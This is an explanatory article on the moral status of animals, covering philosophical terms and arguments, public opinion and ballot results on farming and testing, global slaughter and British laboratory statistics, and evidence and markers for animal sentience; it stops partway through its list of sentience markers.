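# The moral status of animals, and the gap between how they are valued and how they are treated

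## What does it mean to say that an animal has moral status?

In ethics, debates about the moral status of animals concern whether animals matter morally for their own sake, how much they matter compared with humans, and what people may do to them. Most people say that animals matter and that cruelty to them is wrong. Yet ordinary farming confines and kills animals in very large numbers, and laboratories use them to test medicines, chemicals and scientific theories. Whether these practices conflict with that belief depends on what it means for an animal to "matter", and philosophers have developed a small set of terms to define this precisely.

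### The basic terms

A being has moral status when people can wrong that being itself, so that its treatment matters for its own sake. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) start from a widely accepted contrast between hurting a person and destroying an object. Someone who hurts another person for no reason wrongs that person. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting or a working car may also act wrongly, but they wrong the owner, or others with a claim to the object, rather than the object itself. Dogs are a less clear case. If dogs have moral status, a good reason not to kick a dog is what the kick does to the dog. If they don't, kicking a dog is wrong only insofar as it affects someone else, such as its owner.

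Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. *Theories of Moral Considerability* (Spelman, 2022) surveys five candidates: being rational, being human, being sentient, being alive, and helping an ecosystem to flourish. The definition of moral status is compatible with all five.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A pig frightened in a lorry is sentient, whereas a thermostat reacts to heat without feeling anything. *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021) defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, thirst, comfort and joy. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any conscious experience. To avoid this ambiguity, the British psychologist Richard Ryder uses his own word, "painient", for a being that can suffer in any way (*Speciesism and Painism*,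 2023).

A being has an interest in whatever makes its life go better or worse. The philosopher Peter Singer (1974) points out in *All Animals Are Equal* that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because nothing can affect a stone's welfare, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. An animal can have an interest in something it doesn't want, as a dog does in being vaccinated.

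Philosophers disagree about what counts as an interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* describes three positions. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Preference theorists count the satisfaction of whatever the animal wants. Objective-list theorists add goods such as freedom, play and company, whether or not the animal misses them. The choice has practical consequences. Some hedonists have argued that engineering farm animals to feel no pain would be an acceptable response to their plight. That proposal looks much worse to anyone who thinks an animal's life can go badly without pain.

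A moral agent is someone who can be held to moral duties, and a moral patient is a being to whom agents owe duties. An adult farmer is both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, the American philosopher Tom Regan (1983) argues that agents can apply impartial principles to a choice and then act on them or fail to. A being without that ability can cause terrible harm and still do nothing wrong, but he adds that agents can act wrongly towards it, as when someone beats a small child. Regan uses "patient" only for beings that are not agents, while the wider usage above includes adult humans. On either usage, a cow's lack of duties does not show that nobody has duties to it.

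A direct duty is one that people owe to the animal. An indirect duty concerns the animal, but people owe it to someone else. Regan (1985), in an essay also called *The Case for Animal Rights*, gives the example of a neighbour who kicks your dog. On the indirect view, the neighbour has wronged you by upsetting you or damaging your property, much as if they had smashed your windscreen. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held such a view. He thought that a man who shoots a dog too old to work fails in no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals grow hard towards other people.

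DeGrazia and Millum test the indirect view with a case that has no human victim. Someone beats a bird to death, nobody owns the bird, and nobody will ever find out. The beating still seems wrong, and they conclude that the only adequate explanation is that it wrongs the bird. Kant's version of the indirect view partly survives this test, since a secret beating could harden the person who does it. But then the beating would be wrong only because of a psychological side effect, and few people would withdraw their judgement on learning that the culprit remained gentle with humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals similarly objects that someone who sets fire to a cat wrongs the cat, whatever else the act does.

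Equal consideration means giving the same weight to equally strong interests, whoever has them. If a pig and a person would suffer equally from a burn, the pig's pain counts as much as the person's. The principle does not require treating them the same way, because different interests often call for different treatment. Singer remarks, for example, that it is meaningless to talk of a pig's right to vote, because a pig cannot vote.

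Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. A person who cares less about a dog's broken leg than about a child's equally painful one, solely because the dog is a dog, is speciesist in this sense. Some authors define the word so that speciesism is always wrong. Ryder calls it an irrational prejudice, like racism and sexism, so on his usage "justified speciesism" is a contradiction. The neutral definition above is better for setting out the disagreement because it leaves open whether speciesism can be justified.

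### Whether an animal counts, how much, and what follows

People arguing about animals often treat three questions as one: whether an animal counts morally at all, how much it counts, and what people may do to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on animals compares having moral status to showing up on a radar screen, where the strength and position of the signal are separate questions.

Knowing that an animal has moral status does not settle how we may treat it. Spelman notes that even if all sentient beings deserve moral consideration, it does not follow that eating meat is wrong. We would also need to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against those of others. DeGrazia and Millum hold that every sentient being has moral status and that comparable interests count equally. But they also think it can be permissible to sacrifice one being's interests for a greater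 benefit to another, unless the first has rights that forbid it. In their view, sentient animals without self-awareness have no such rights. Someone could therefore accept that such an animal's pain counts as much as a person's and still approve an experiment on it. Regan would refuse, because he thinks that many animals have a right that rules out using them as resources.

How people ought to treat a being depends on more than its moral status, so a duty to favor one being over another does not prove that the favored one has higher status. Suppose a rescuer can save either a rabbit or an adult human from drowning, and ought to save the human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that the human may have far more to lose by dying, which would make the reason to save the human stronger even if the two had equal status. Similarly, it may be worse for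 a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's because of the parent's relationship to the child, though both children have the same status.

Moral theories also disagree about what moral status is. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare, a being has moral status if its welfare is included in that total. Many other philosophers think moral status gives a being a claim that can prevail even when overriding it would produce more total welfare. Some of them add that status comes in degrees, and reserve "full moral status" for beings whom it is almost never permissible to kill or experiment on, even to save several others. Most people grant that level of protection to all human infants but not to most animals.

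### Four claims that cannot all be true

We can now state the conflict between belief and practice as four claims, each somewhat plausible on its own.

1. Many farmed and tested animals have minds that matter morally.
2. It is wrong to harm such beings seriously without a strong reason.
3. Ordinary farming and much testing harm them seriously without a strong reason.
4. Ordinary farming and testing are permissible.

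The first three claims rule out the fourth. Suppose a hen on an ordinary egg farm is one of the animals in claim 1, so she has a mind that matters. By claim 3, the farm seriously harms her without a strong reason. By claim 2, harming such a being in this way is wrong. A practice that consists largely of wrongful acts is not permissible, so if the hen's case is typical, ordinary farming is not permissible and claim 4 is false.

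The argument applies less broadly to testing than to farming, because claim 3 covers only "much" testing. That might include a test of a new cosmetic but not a trial of an urgently needed vaccine. Claim 3 still contradicts claim 4, on which ordinary farming and testing are both acceptable, but someone could accept the argument and condemn farming while defending a good part of medical research.

Laying out the claims this way shows that at least one must be rejected, but not which. The claims also differ in kind, so no single kind of evidence could settle the matter. Claim 1 depends largely on facts about animals, at least if "minds that matter morally" means sentient minds. Claim 2 is a moral principle. Claim 3 combines facts about what happens on farms and in laboratories with a judgement about which reasons are strong.

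Someone who rejects claim 1 denies that animals have minds that matter. They can deny this of all animals or only of some, granting feelings to cows but not to shrimps. Regan's 2004 preface to *The Case for Animal Rights* describes the philosopher R. G. Frey as a critic who accepts that animals have pleasant and painful sensations but denies that they have desires, memory or plans. If the capacity for pain is enough for a mind to matter, a position like this does not reject claim 1.

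One can also accept that pigs and rats suffer but reject claim 2, the principle that serious harm to them needs a strong reason. This amounts to denying their moral status or lowering it. Kant's indirect view denies it, as does the contractarian view that Regan describes and attacks, on which morality is a set of rules that people agree to for their mutual benefit. Animals cannot join the agreement, so they are protected only where enough people care about them, as people care about pets and seals but seldom about laboratory rats. A less drastic position, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* also describes, gives animals direct protection because they are sentient but puts human interests first when the two conflict, on the ground that humans are rational, autonomous and self-conscious. How far this position weakens claim 2 depends on how much less weight it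 gives to animals' interests. If a hen's suffering counts for half as much as a person's, cheaper eggs may still not justify months of it.

Someone can dispute claim 3 by questioning the harm or the reasons for it. A defender of farming may say that well-kept animals live good lives and lose little by a painless death, or may point to nutrition and livelihoods. A defender of testing will point to treatments for disease. These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on animals describes a family in the far north that kills a seal to survive a bitter winter, which is plainly a stronger reason than a shopper's preference for one dinner over another. Singer argues that meat-eating in industrial societies serves no purpose more important than taste, because people can meet their nutritional needs from plants. If he is right, claim 3 is hard to deny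 for most farming, but his argument doesn't affect the case for medical research.

The remaining option is to give up claim 4 and condemn the practice. Critics often treat this conclusion as a sign that the reasoning is wrong, since it implies that a very large number of ordinary people take part in a serious wrong. Spelman reports the complaint that a theory based on sentience makes industrial farming and biomedical research deeply problematic, and replies that they may be.

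### How the modern debate began

The best-known early statement of the case for animals comes from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he compared the legal position of animals with that of slaves. He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason. He rejected reason and speech as the dividing line because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old human infant. Even if that were false, he thought, it would not matter, because the question was "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

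Bentham asked people to give up little, which is easy to overlook because later campaigners have quoted the line so often. In the same passage he defended eating animals, arguing that they do not dread the future as humans do and that death at human hands is usually quicker and less painful than death in nature. But he could find no reason to allow people to torment them. In terms of the four claims, Bentham accepted that animals have minds that matter and that cruelty needs a justification, but he did not think killing them for food was in itself a serious harm.

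Others found the idea ridiculous. Singer recounts that when Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of the rights of women in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor replied with an anonymous satire, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. Taylor suggested that if her arguments worked for women, they would work equally well for dogs and horses, which he considered absurd. Almost two centuries later, Singer accepted much of the parallel but denied that its conclusion was absurd.

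Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, when he was a clinical psychologist at the Warneford Hospital in Oxford. He felt that the social movements of the 1960s had neglected animals. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the term came to him in the bath, and he used it in a 400-word leaflet that he circulated around the city. In the leaflet, he protested against experiments on animals. He argued that scientists since Darwin had agreed that there is no "magical" biological difference between humans and other animals, and asked why people then made an almost total moral distinction.

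Singer, who had known Ryder at Oxford, used the word in a 1974 essay and credited Ryder with it in a note. His book *Animal Liberation* (1975) brought the argument, which rests on equal consideration of interests, to a wide public. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argued instead that individual animals have a value that no benefit to others can outweigh. DeGrazia (2021), in *Animals and ethics*, credits the two books with helping to make animal ethics a significant area of academic study, in which food and scientific research remain the most closely examined practical topics.

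## How are animals valued, and how are they treated?

Bentham had to argue that an animal's suffering matters, but hardly anyone who answers an opinion poll today disputes it. It is much less clear what people would change for the animals' sake, because their poll answers, votes and shopping conflict. The data on treatment also vary in quality. Official statistics count British laboratory mice individually, while nobody knows to within a trillion how many fish people catch.

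### What people tell pollsters

Since 2003, Gallup, the American polling company, has asked people several times which of three statements is closest to their view: animals should have "the exact same rights as people" against harm and exploitation; they deserve some protection, but people may still use them for human benefit; or they need little protection "since they are just animals". In 2003, 96% favoured at least some protection. *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People* (Riffkin, 2015) reports a May 2015 telephone poll of 497 adults, in which 32% chose equal rights, up from 25% in 2008, while 62% chose some protection and 3% chose little.

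A third of Americans say animals should have the same right as people to be free from exploitation. Taken literally, this would commit them to giving up meat, since nobody may farm and eat an animal with that right. Only around 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, so many respondents must have meant something weaker, perhaps that animals deserve far more protection than they get.

European respondents were just as sympathetic. In 2023 the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, asked around 26,000 people whether their country should better protect the welfare of farmed animals. According to Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026), 84% said yes, and a similar share supported limits on how long animals spend in transport. The welfare question is easy to agree with because it doesn't include a price or specify what better protection would involve.

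People find it harder to give a vague yes when asked about particular practices. In 2021, Bryant Research, a British firm, described common farming practices to about 1,000 British adults. Of these, 96% found it unacceptable to keep pigs for several weeks in cages too small to turn round in, and 94% found it unacceptable to keep chickens in cages about the size of an A4 sheet of paper. Castrating newborn calves by cutting or crushing the testicles had the most support of any practice described, at only 13%.

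American answers from 2025 were similar. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* found that 85% of about 1,000 people surveyed rejected small cages for hens and 82% rejected crowded barns for meat chickens. Even gassing pigs, one of the more widely accepted practices, was unacceptable to 71%. Faunalytics is a research group that works for animal advocates, so it has a stake in the result, but according to Sentient Media, the researchers gave the survey the neutral title "Opinions on Farming Practices" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views.

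Opinion on animal testing is more divided and has moved further. In 2001 almost two-thirds of Americans told Gallup that medical testing on animals was morally acceptable. By 2026 acceptance had fallen to a Gallup record low. *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*, from NAVS, an American group that campaigns against animal experiments, reports that 48% now consider it morally wrong and 45% morally acceptable. The poll covered 1,001 adults in May, according to Christianity Daily's *Americans Becoming More Conservative on Sexual Ethics*, so a three-point lead is too small to show which side is ahead.

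Americans also worry more about animals in laboratories than about animals on farms. In Riffkin's 2015 figures, just over two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about animals in research, compared with 54% for animals raised for food. Farms hold vastly more animals, and a medical experiment usually offers a greater benefit than a meal, so Americans are less concerned about the use that does more harm and usually has the weaker justification.

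### Would people really ban factory farming?

Surprisingly many people tell pollsters they support outright bans on slaughterhouses and factory farming. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) describes a survey that the Sentience Institute, an American think tank, has run since 2017, with samples that the polling firm Ipsos recruits to match the census. In the first round, 1,094 adults were asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses." About 43% supported that ban, and 42% supported a ban on factory farming. The headline figures were higher, at 47% and 49%, because they left out people with no opinion.

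Of the same respondents, 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them otherwise, although closing every slaughterhouse would take that choice away. Norwood and Murray, at Oklahoma State University, suspected that some people had not understood the question. They repeated the poll in 2018, found similar support, and then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock die and that without them there would be no meat. About 27% of the supporters said they had not. Excluding them reduced support from 47% to 34%.

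Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* argues that even this check was too gentle, because respondents could avoid embarrassment by claiming to have understood all along. In 2022, the think tank ran its own experiment with 700 Americans, who all read a definition of a slaughterhouse and one argument on each side before answering. Support was 20%, but only 8% in the half of the sample who were also asked to explain their answer. Both estimates are rough, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 11% to 35% and 4% to 14%. A larger survey of 2,698 people, who all had to give reasons, produced a firmer estimate of 16% in favour and 68% against.

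This is good evidence that few Americans would vote to close slaughterhouses, but weaker evidence of what they think about factory farming. The argument for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, and the argument against it included an assurance that current practices are humane. Someone who objects to cages but not to killing had good reason to answer no. In a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the UK and the US, 56% of UK respondents and 45% of US respondents supported a ban on factory farming itself, after questions about what happens on farms. These figures don't show how many would still support the ban after hearing what it would cost.

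### Votes and purchases

Ballots are a harder test than polls, because voters have usually heard both campaigns and have to live with the result.

| Place and year | Proposal | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | End close confinement of hens, sows and veal calves, and sales from farms that use it | about 78% |
| California, 2018 (Proposition 12) | Set minimum space for the same animals, and ban sales from farms that provide less | about 63% |
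| Switzerland, 2022 | Ban factory farming, with up to 25 years to adapt | about 37% |
| Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 2022 | Ban new slaughterhouses inside the city | 48% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses inside the city | about 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large intensive livestock farms | about 15% |

The two American measures that passed changed how animals live but still allowed eggs and pork to be sold. Voters rejected every proposal to close a type of business or prevent it from opening. Local circumstances explain part of this. Denver had a single slaughterhouse, whose workers would have lost their jobs, and Sonoma is a farming county. The Sioux Falls campaigners said they did not object to slaughterhouses outside the city, so even the 48% vote for the ban there had little to do with animals. In Switzerland, the law had long forbidden battery cages, so opponents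 could argue that animals already had enough protection. They could also argue that the proposal, which covered imports as well, would make food more expensive.

People have voted to ban caged eggs while continuing to buy them, a pattern economists call the vote-buy gap. When Massachusetts passed its measure, only about one American hen in ten lived outside a cage, which suggests that most buyers nationally were still choosing the cheaper eggs. The cage-free share of the American flock has since risen to around 40%, but state bans and promises by food companies account for much of the rise, so the figure no longer measures what shoppers prefer. In Britain, where caged eggs are still legal, only about 23% of hens live in cages, partly because some supermarkets stopped stocking caged eggs.

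One reason for the gap is that people can answer a hypothetical question without spending any money. In *Chewing It Over*, a British report on attitudes to eating less meat, 66% of meat eaters said they would pay more for higher-welfare meat. Saying so makes a person look kind, but in the shop they have to pay the higher price and nobody is watching. Some people cannot afford the difference. A member of one of the report's focus groups suggested abolishing factory farming and then subsidising meat for those who could no longer afford it.

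Someone can vote to ban caged eggs and still buy them without being a hypocrite. Suppose cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per dozen. A shopper who pays the extra dollar changes about two weeks of one hen's life, since a hen takes roughly that long to lay a dozen eggs. A ban costs the shopper the same dollar but moves millions of hens out of cages, because everyone else has to pay too. Similarly, a person may favour a tax for flood defences but never donate to the treasury. On this reasoning, purchases understate how much people value the hens. Votes may overstate it, because a single ballot almost never decides the outcome, so voting for the ban adds almost nothing to what a voter can expect to pay.

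Shoppers also know little about what they are buying. In a 2020 YouGov poll, 78% of Britons did not know how often slaughterhouses use carbon dioxide. Plant Based News' *Most Brits Believe Factory Farming Prioritizes Money Over Animal Welfare* describes a survey of 5,204 people commissioned by a vegan food brand. Fewer than 15% knew that nearly all British chickens come from factory farms, and many thought the birds lived for three to six months. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, since most people who have just read a description of a farming practice and condemned it go on eating meat. Psychologists have proposed further reasons that concern how meat eaters think about animals' minds.

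Together, the polls, ballots and purchases suggest that most people want to keep eating farm animals but want them to live better, and will accept some cost if everyone shares it. This view is close to Bentham's, and it conflicts with ordinary farming only to the extent that farms fail to give animals better lives.

### How many animals farming and fishing kill

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) collects slaughter figures from governments. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses them to report a total of 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The species figures below are for 2021 and come from Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023). The fish figures are estimates by researchers at the charity Fishcount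 and their co-authors.

| Animals | Killed per year |
|---|---|
| Chickens | 73.8 billion |
| Ducks | 4.3 billion |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion |
| Sheep | 617 million |
| Goats | 501 million |
| Cattle | 332 million |
| Farmed fish (2019) | 124 billion (range 78–171 billion) |
| Wild-caught fish (average, 2000–2019) | 1.1–2.2 trillion |

Chickens make up most of the animals slaughtered for meat because they are small. It takes many chickens to yield as much meat as one cow, so a country that switches from beef to chicken kills more animals even if it eats no more meat. In the UK, the shift to poultry has raised the number of animals slaughtered by around 20% in a decade.

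The figures for land animals are inexact. Some governments report late or not at all, and FAO staff fill the gaps with estimates. For Bangladesh, the database once showed 301 million laying hens but only 275 million chickens in total. The figures also cover only animals slaughtered for meat, so they leave out the male chicks that hatcheries kill on their first day because they will never lay eggs. UK hatcheries alone kill about 42 million of these chicks a year.

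Fish are much harder to count, because the FAO records them by weight. Researchers estimate the number of individuals by dividing the total weight of each species by the typical weight of one fish. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) gives the 124 billion in the table, whereas the Sentience Institute estimates 77 billion for the same year, with a range from 29 to 149 billion. The estimate for wild fish depends heavily on the Peruvian anchovy, a small fish that makes up more than a quarter of the total and whose catch can fall by more than half from one year to another. About half of all wild-caught fish become fishmeal and oil, much of which is fed to other animals. The wild total is probably too low, because it omits illegal catches and fish that crews throw back dead. None of these figures includes shrimps, crabs or other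 crustaceans.

There is no agreed definition of a factory farm. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains the usual American measure, which counts farms that confine animals for at least 45 days a year and hold at least a minimum number of them, far higher for chickens than for cows. The measure ignores how much space each animal has, though large farms with plenty of room are probably rare. By this measure, the Sentience Institute estimates that 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms, including 98.6% of pigs and over 99.9% of meat chickens but 74.9% of cows.

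The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of the world's farmed land animals are factory-farmed, as are over 90% of all farmed animals, on the assumption that virtually all fish farms qualify. It warns that the land figure relies on an older source with an unclear method. That figure also covers only the animals alive at one time. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, so they make up a larger share of the animals killed in a year than of those alive on a given day, and the factory-farmed share of a year's slaughter is likely to be higher than 74%. The campaign group World Animal Protection counts 76 billion factory-farmed animals in 2020 (*Factory Farming*, 2025).

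### From birth to slaughter

A broiler, a chicken raised for meat, hatches in an incubator and never meets its mother. Within a day or so, workers pack the chicks into trays and drive them to a shed that may hold tens of thousands of birds, loose on a floor of wood shavings. The shed becomes more crowded as they grow. EU law allows farms that meet certain conditions to keep up to 42 kilograms of chicken per square metre. At 2.3 kilograms a bird, that is about 18 chickens, each with less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper.

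Breeders have selected chickens raised for meat to grow fast and put on breast meat, and their legs and hearts often cannot support that growth. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* reports that by six weeks many have trouble standing for more than a short while and lie down for most of the day. In a 2008 study, Toby Knowles and colleagues at the University of Bristol scored the walking of 51,000 birds in British flocks at an average age of 40 days. About 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk at all. Wet litter can also burn the skin of the birds' feet and legs.

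When the chickens are around six weeks old and could still live for years, the farmer stops feeding them and a catching team loads them into crates. At some slaughterhouses, workers hang the birds by the legs from metal shackles, which carry them through an electrified water bath and then past a blade. Others stun the birds with gas while they are still in their crates.

A breeding sow's life is longer and more repetitive. On an ordinary indoor farm, workers cut off part of her tail in her first days and may clip her teeth, typically without pain relief. They dock tails because pigs in crowded or barren pens bite them, and they clip teeth because piglets' sharp teeth injure their mother. About 85% of British piglets have their tails docked. Workers separate the young sow from her mother at three or four weeks and first inseminate her at about eight months.

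A sow's pregnancy lasts just under four months. On many farms in the United States and elsewhere, she spends it in a gestation crate, a metal stall in which she can stand up and lie down but not turn round. The crate prevents fights between sows. EU law allows a sow to be kept in one only until four weeks after insemination, and Britain banned such stalls in 1999. Shortly before she gives birth, the farmer moves her to a farrowing crate, which is just as narrow but has room beside her for the piglets and makes her less likely to crush them. According to Our World in Data, 60% of British sows, about 200,000 animals, are kept in narrow crates for weeks at a time. Given the 1999 ban, these must be farrowing crates. After three or four weeks the farmer takes her piglets away, and within days she is ready to be inseminated again.

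A breeding sow has a little over two litters a year. The farmer sends her to slaughter when her litters shrink or her legs fail, often at around three years old. Many large slaughterhouses stun pigs with carbon dioxide, which makes them gasp and try to escape before they lose consciousness.

Animals in intensive systems ordinarily live this way, though some broilers and sows go outdoors, and some countries forbid practices that others allow. People who work with these animals care about what happens to them. In a 2025 study of around 300 current or former British farmers, 68% described sending animals to slaughter as hard.

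### Turning a life into hours of pain

Descriptions like these do not show which hardships matter most or how much a reform would help. The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, tries to answer both questions by estimating how long an average animal spends at each of four levels of pain. Pain here includes fear, frustration and other distress. An animal can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain interferes with what the animal does, though it can still eat, move about and be distracted. Disabling pain takes up most of its attention and leaves almost no room for pleasure. Excruciating pain is more than an animal can bear, even briefly.

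The researchers list the common problems in an animal's life and divide each into phases, such as the hours after a fracture and the weeks of healing. For each phase, they review the evidence, including changes in behaviour and whether painkillers reverse them, and estimate the probability that the pain is at each level. They then multiply these probabilities by the length of the phase and the share of animals affected, and add up the results.

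A hypothetical injury causes 160 waking hours of pain, with a 30% probability that the pain is disabling and a 70% probability that it is hurtful. A hen with the injury can expect 48 hours of disabling pain. If a quarter of the flock has the injury, it adds 12 hours of disabling pain to the average hen's total.

Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso, who developed the method, used it to estimate that a laying hen in a conventional cage spends about 431 hours of her laying life in disabling pain, compared with 156 hours in a cage-free aviary (a barn with several levels, perches and nests). The aviary also spares her roughly 2,300 hours of hurtful pain. Much of the difference comes from frustration, since a caged hen has a strong urge to find a nest before laying each egg but has nowhere to make one. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* cites research showing that slower-growing chickens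 also spend less time in pain than standard breeds.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Nobody can measure whether a hen without a nest is in hurtful or disabling distress, so the result depends on the judgement of the people who set the probabilities. Causes of suffering can overlap, so adding them up may count the same hour twice. If one housing system causes more hurtful pain and another more disabling pain, someone has to decide how many hours of hurtful pain equal an hour of disabling pain before the two systems can be compared. The totals also leave out pleasure and the loss of life, which matter to anyone who thinks that a good life could justify some pain or that an early death is itself a harm.

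The estimates are most useful when one system causes less pain at every level of intensity, as the aviary does on these figures. Nobody then has to decide how much mild pain is as bad as an hour of severe pain, and a critic would have to show that the researchers misjudged the cage relative to the aviary, not just that their numbers are rough. The estimates are much weaker evidence for comparing a hen with a pig, because an hour of disabling pain may not feel equally bad to both.

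### Animals in laboratories

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures on animal experiments. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.54 million procedures, the lowest number since the present law took effect in 1986. A procedure counts if it may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. Only 1.32 million of the procedures were experiments. The other 1.22 million were the creation and breeding of genetically altered animals, mostly mice, that researchers did not then use in experiments.

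Mice accounted for 56% of the experimental procedures, fish for 16%, birds for 10% and rats for 9%. Species with special legal protection made up about 1%. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) lists 12,101 procedures on horses, 2,889 on dogs, 2,236 on monkeys and 91 on cats. Of the experiments, 54% were basic research into how bodies work, most often the nervous system, the immune system and cancer. A further 26% were applied research on diseases and treatments. Tests that regulators require, mainly of medicines, made up 19%, and no experiments tested cosmetics.

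About 1.3% of the experiments (17,593 procedures) were severe, meaning that they caused a major departure from the animal's usual health and well-being. The Home Office groups the other 99% together, but 380,935 of those were moderate, such as surgery under anaesthetic with good pain relief afterwards. Moderate and severe procedures together make up 30% of experiments. Laboratories must record a procedure as severe if the animal is found dead, unless they can establish that it did not suffer badly first, so some procedures recorded as severe may not have caused severe suffering.

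The severe share was 3.4% a year earlier. In a statement that Hobson quotes, Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that defends animal experiments, points to safety tests, where severe outcomes fell from more than 35,000 to about 3,500. The number of mice used to test the strength of product batches fell from 52,213 to 412 in the same year. New methods may have replaced the animals, or companies may have moved the tests abroad, in which case the suffering continues but is no longer counted in the British statistics.

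Other omissions are permanent. The figures exclude genetically unaltered animals that laboratories breed but never use, and the severity ratings ignore harm from housing and transport. The figures also leave out crabs, lobsters and insects, because the law covers only vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses.

The European Union and Norway together reported using more than eight million animals in experiments in 2022. That total leaves out surplus animals, which laboratories breed and kill without using. EU countries have to count them only every five years, and they can outnumber the animals used in experiments. In the first count, for 2017, the European Commission found about 12.6 million. Official American figures omit most of the country's laboratory animals because the main federal law does not cover fish, or mice and rats bred for research.

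Most countries publish no comparable figures, so any world total is largely extrapolation. Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez, of the campaign group Cruelty Free International, estimated a total of about 192 million animals for 2015, including surplus animals and those killed for their tissue. If that is roughly right, slaughterhouses kill more than 400 land animals for every animal laboratories use.

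## Which animals can suffer, and how can anyone tell?

The totals for farms and fisheries include both cows and anchovies. Claim 1, that many farmed and tested animals have minds that matter morally, is easy to accept for cows. Anchovies and shrimps are harder to judge, and people kill far more of them. Most of the relevant research is about pain, because it is the feeling that worries people most.

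### Detecting damage and feeling pain

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, such as extreme heat, acid or a cut, by specialised nerve cells called nociceptors. Pain is a feeling, and an animal could have nociception without it. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls their hand back before they feel pain, so a similar movement in an animal is poor evidence that it felt anything. Birch and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, report that even an octopus's severed arm pulls away from a pinch or from acid, though not from a gentle touch.

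Human pain has a sensory side (perceiving an injury in a certain place) and an affective side (feeling bad). The affective side is the main source of ethical concern. According to *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (2022), some conditions change how much pain people report without changing their reflexes, and others do the reverse. Researchers know this only because people can report what they feel, which an animal such as a trout cannot do.

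A response more complicated than a reflex is better evidence of feeling, but one can always imagine a mechanism that produces the behaviour without any feeling. The same is true of other people's behaviour, yet nobody seriously doubts that other people feel pain, partly because they say so and partly because their brains are similar to ours. Similar brains are also a reason to think other mammals feel pain, since they share the neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the brain most closely linked to human experience. Almost all scientists accept that mammals are sentient.

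Birds have no neocortex, but they have a structure with similar patterns of connection. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review from October 2026, describes repeated, column-like circuits in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls. Few scientists think the remaining differences between bird and mammal brains could determine whether a bird feels anything, though the similarities do not prove that a pigeon feels what a rat feels.

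Comparing an animal's brain with ours is less helpful for fish, whose brains contain nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, and it fails for crabs and octopuses. Their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and their brains lack the vertebrate division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. But different structures can support the same ability. An octopus, for example, sees well with an eye built very differently from a mammal's.

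### Eight markers of sentience

For animals with such different brains, Birch and colleagues look for markers, features that make sentience more likely without proving it. They started from a list that a working party of Britain's Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind, but they thought some of its criteria were too easy to meet. An animal could meet one of them by reacting to harm much as a human does, which might be only a reflex. Their own list has four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour.

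1. The animal has nociceptors. This is the weakest marker, since an animal could detect damage and feel nothing.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses. In humans and other mammals, consciousness appears to depend on such regions.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions. Without this link, a sign of damage might trigger only local reflexes.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm in a way that fits a reduction in pain. A drug that merely makes the animal sluggish is not good evidence.
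5. It trades off harm against reward, putting up with more harm when the reward is better. This suggests that the brain weighs the two on a common scale, which goes beyond one reflex blocking another.
6. It protects an injured part flexibly, for instance by grooming or guarding a wound, so its brain probably represents where the injury is.
7. It learns to associate harm with a signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Harder kinds of learning count for more, because people can learn simple associations without being aware of them.
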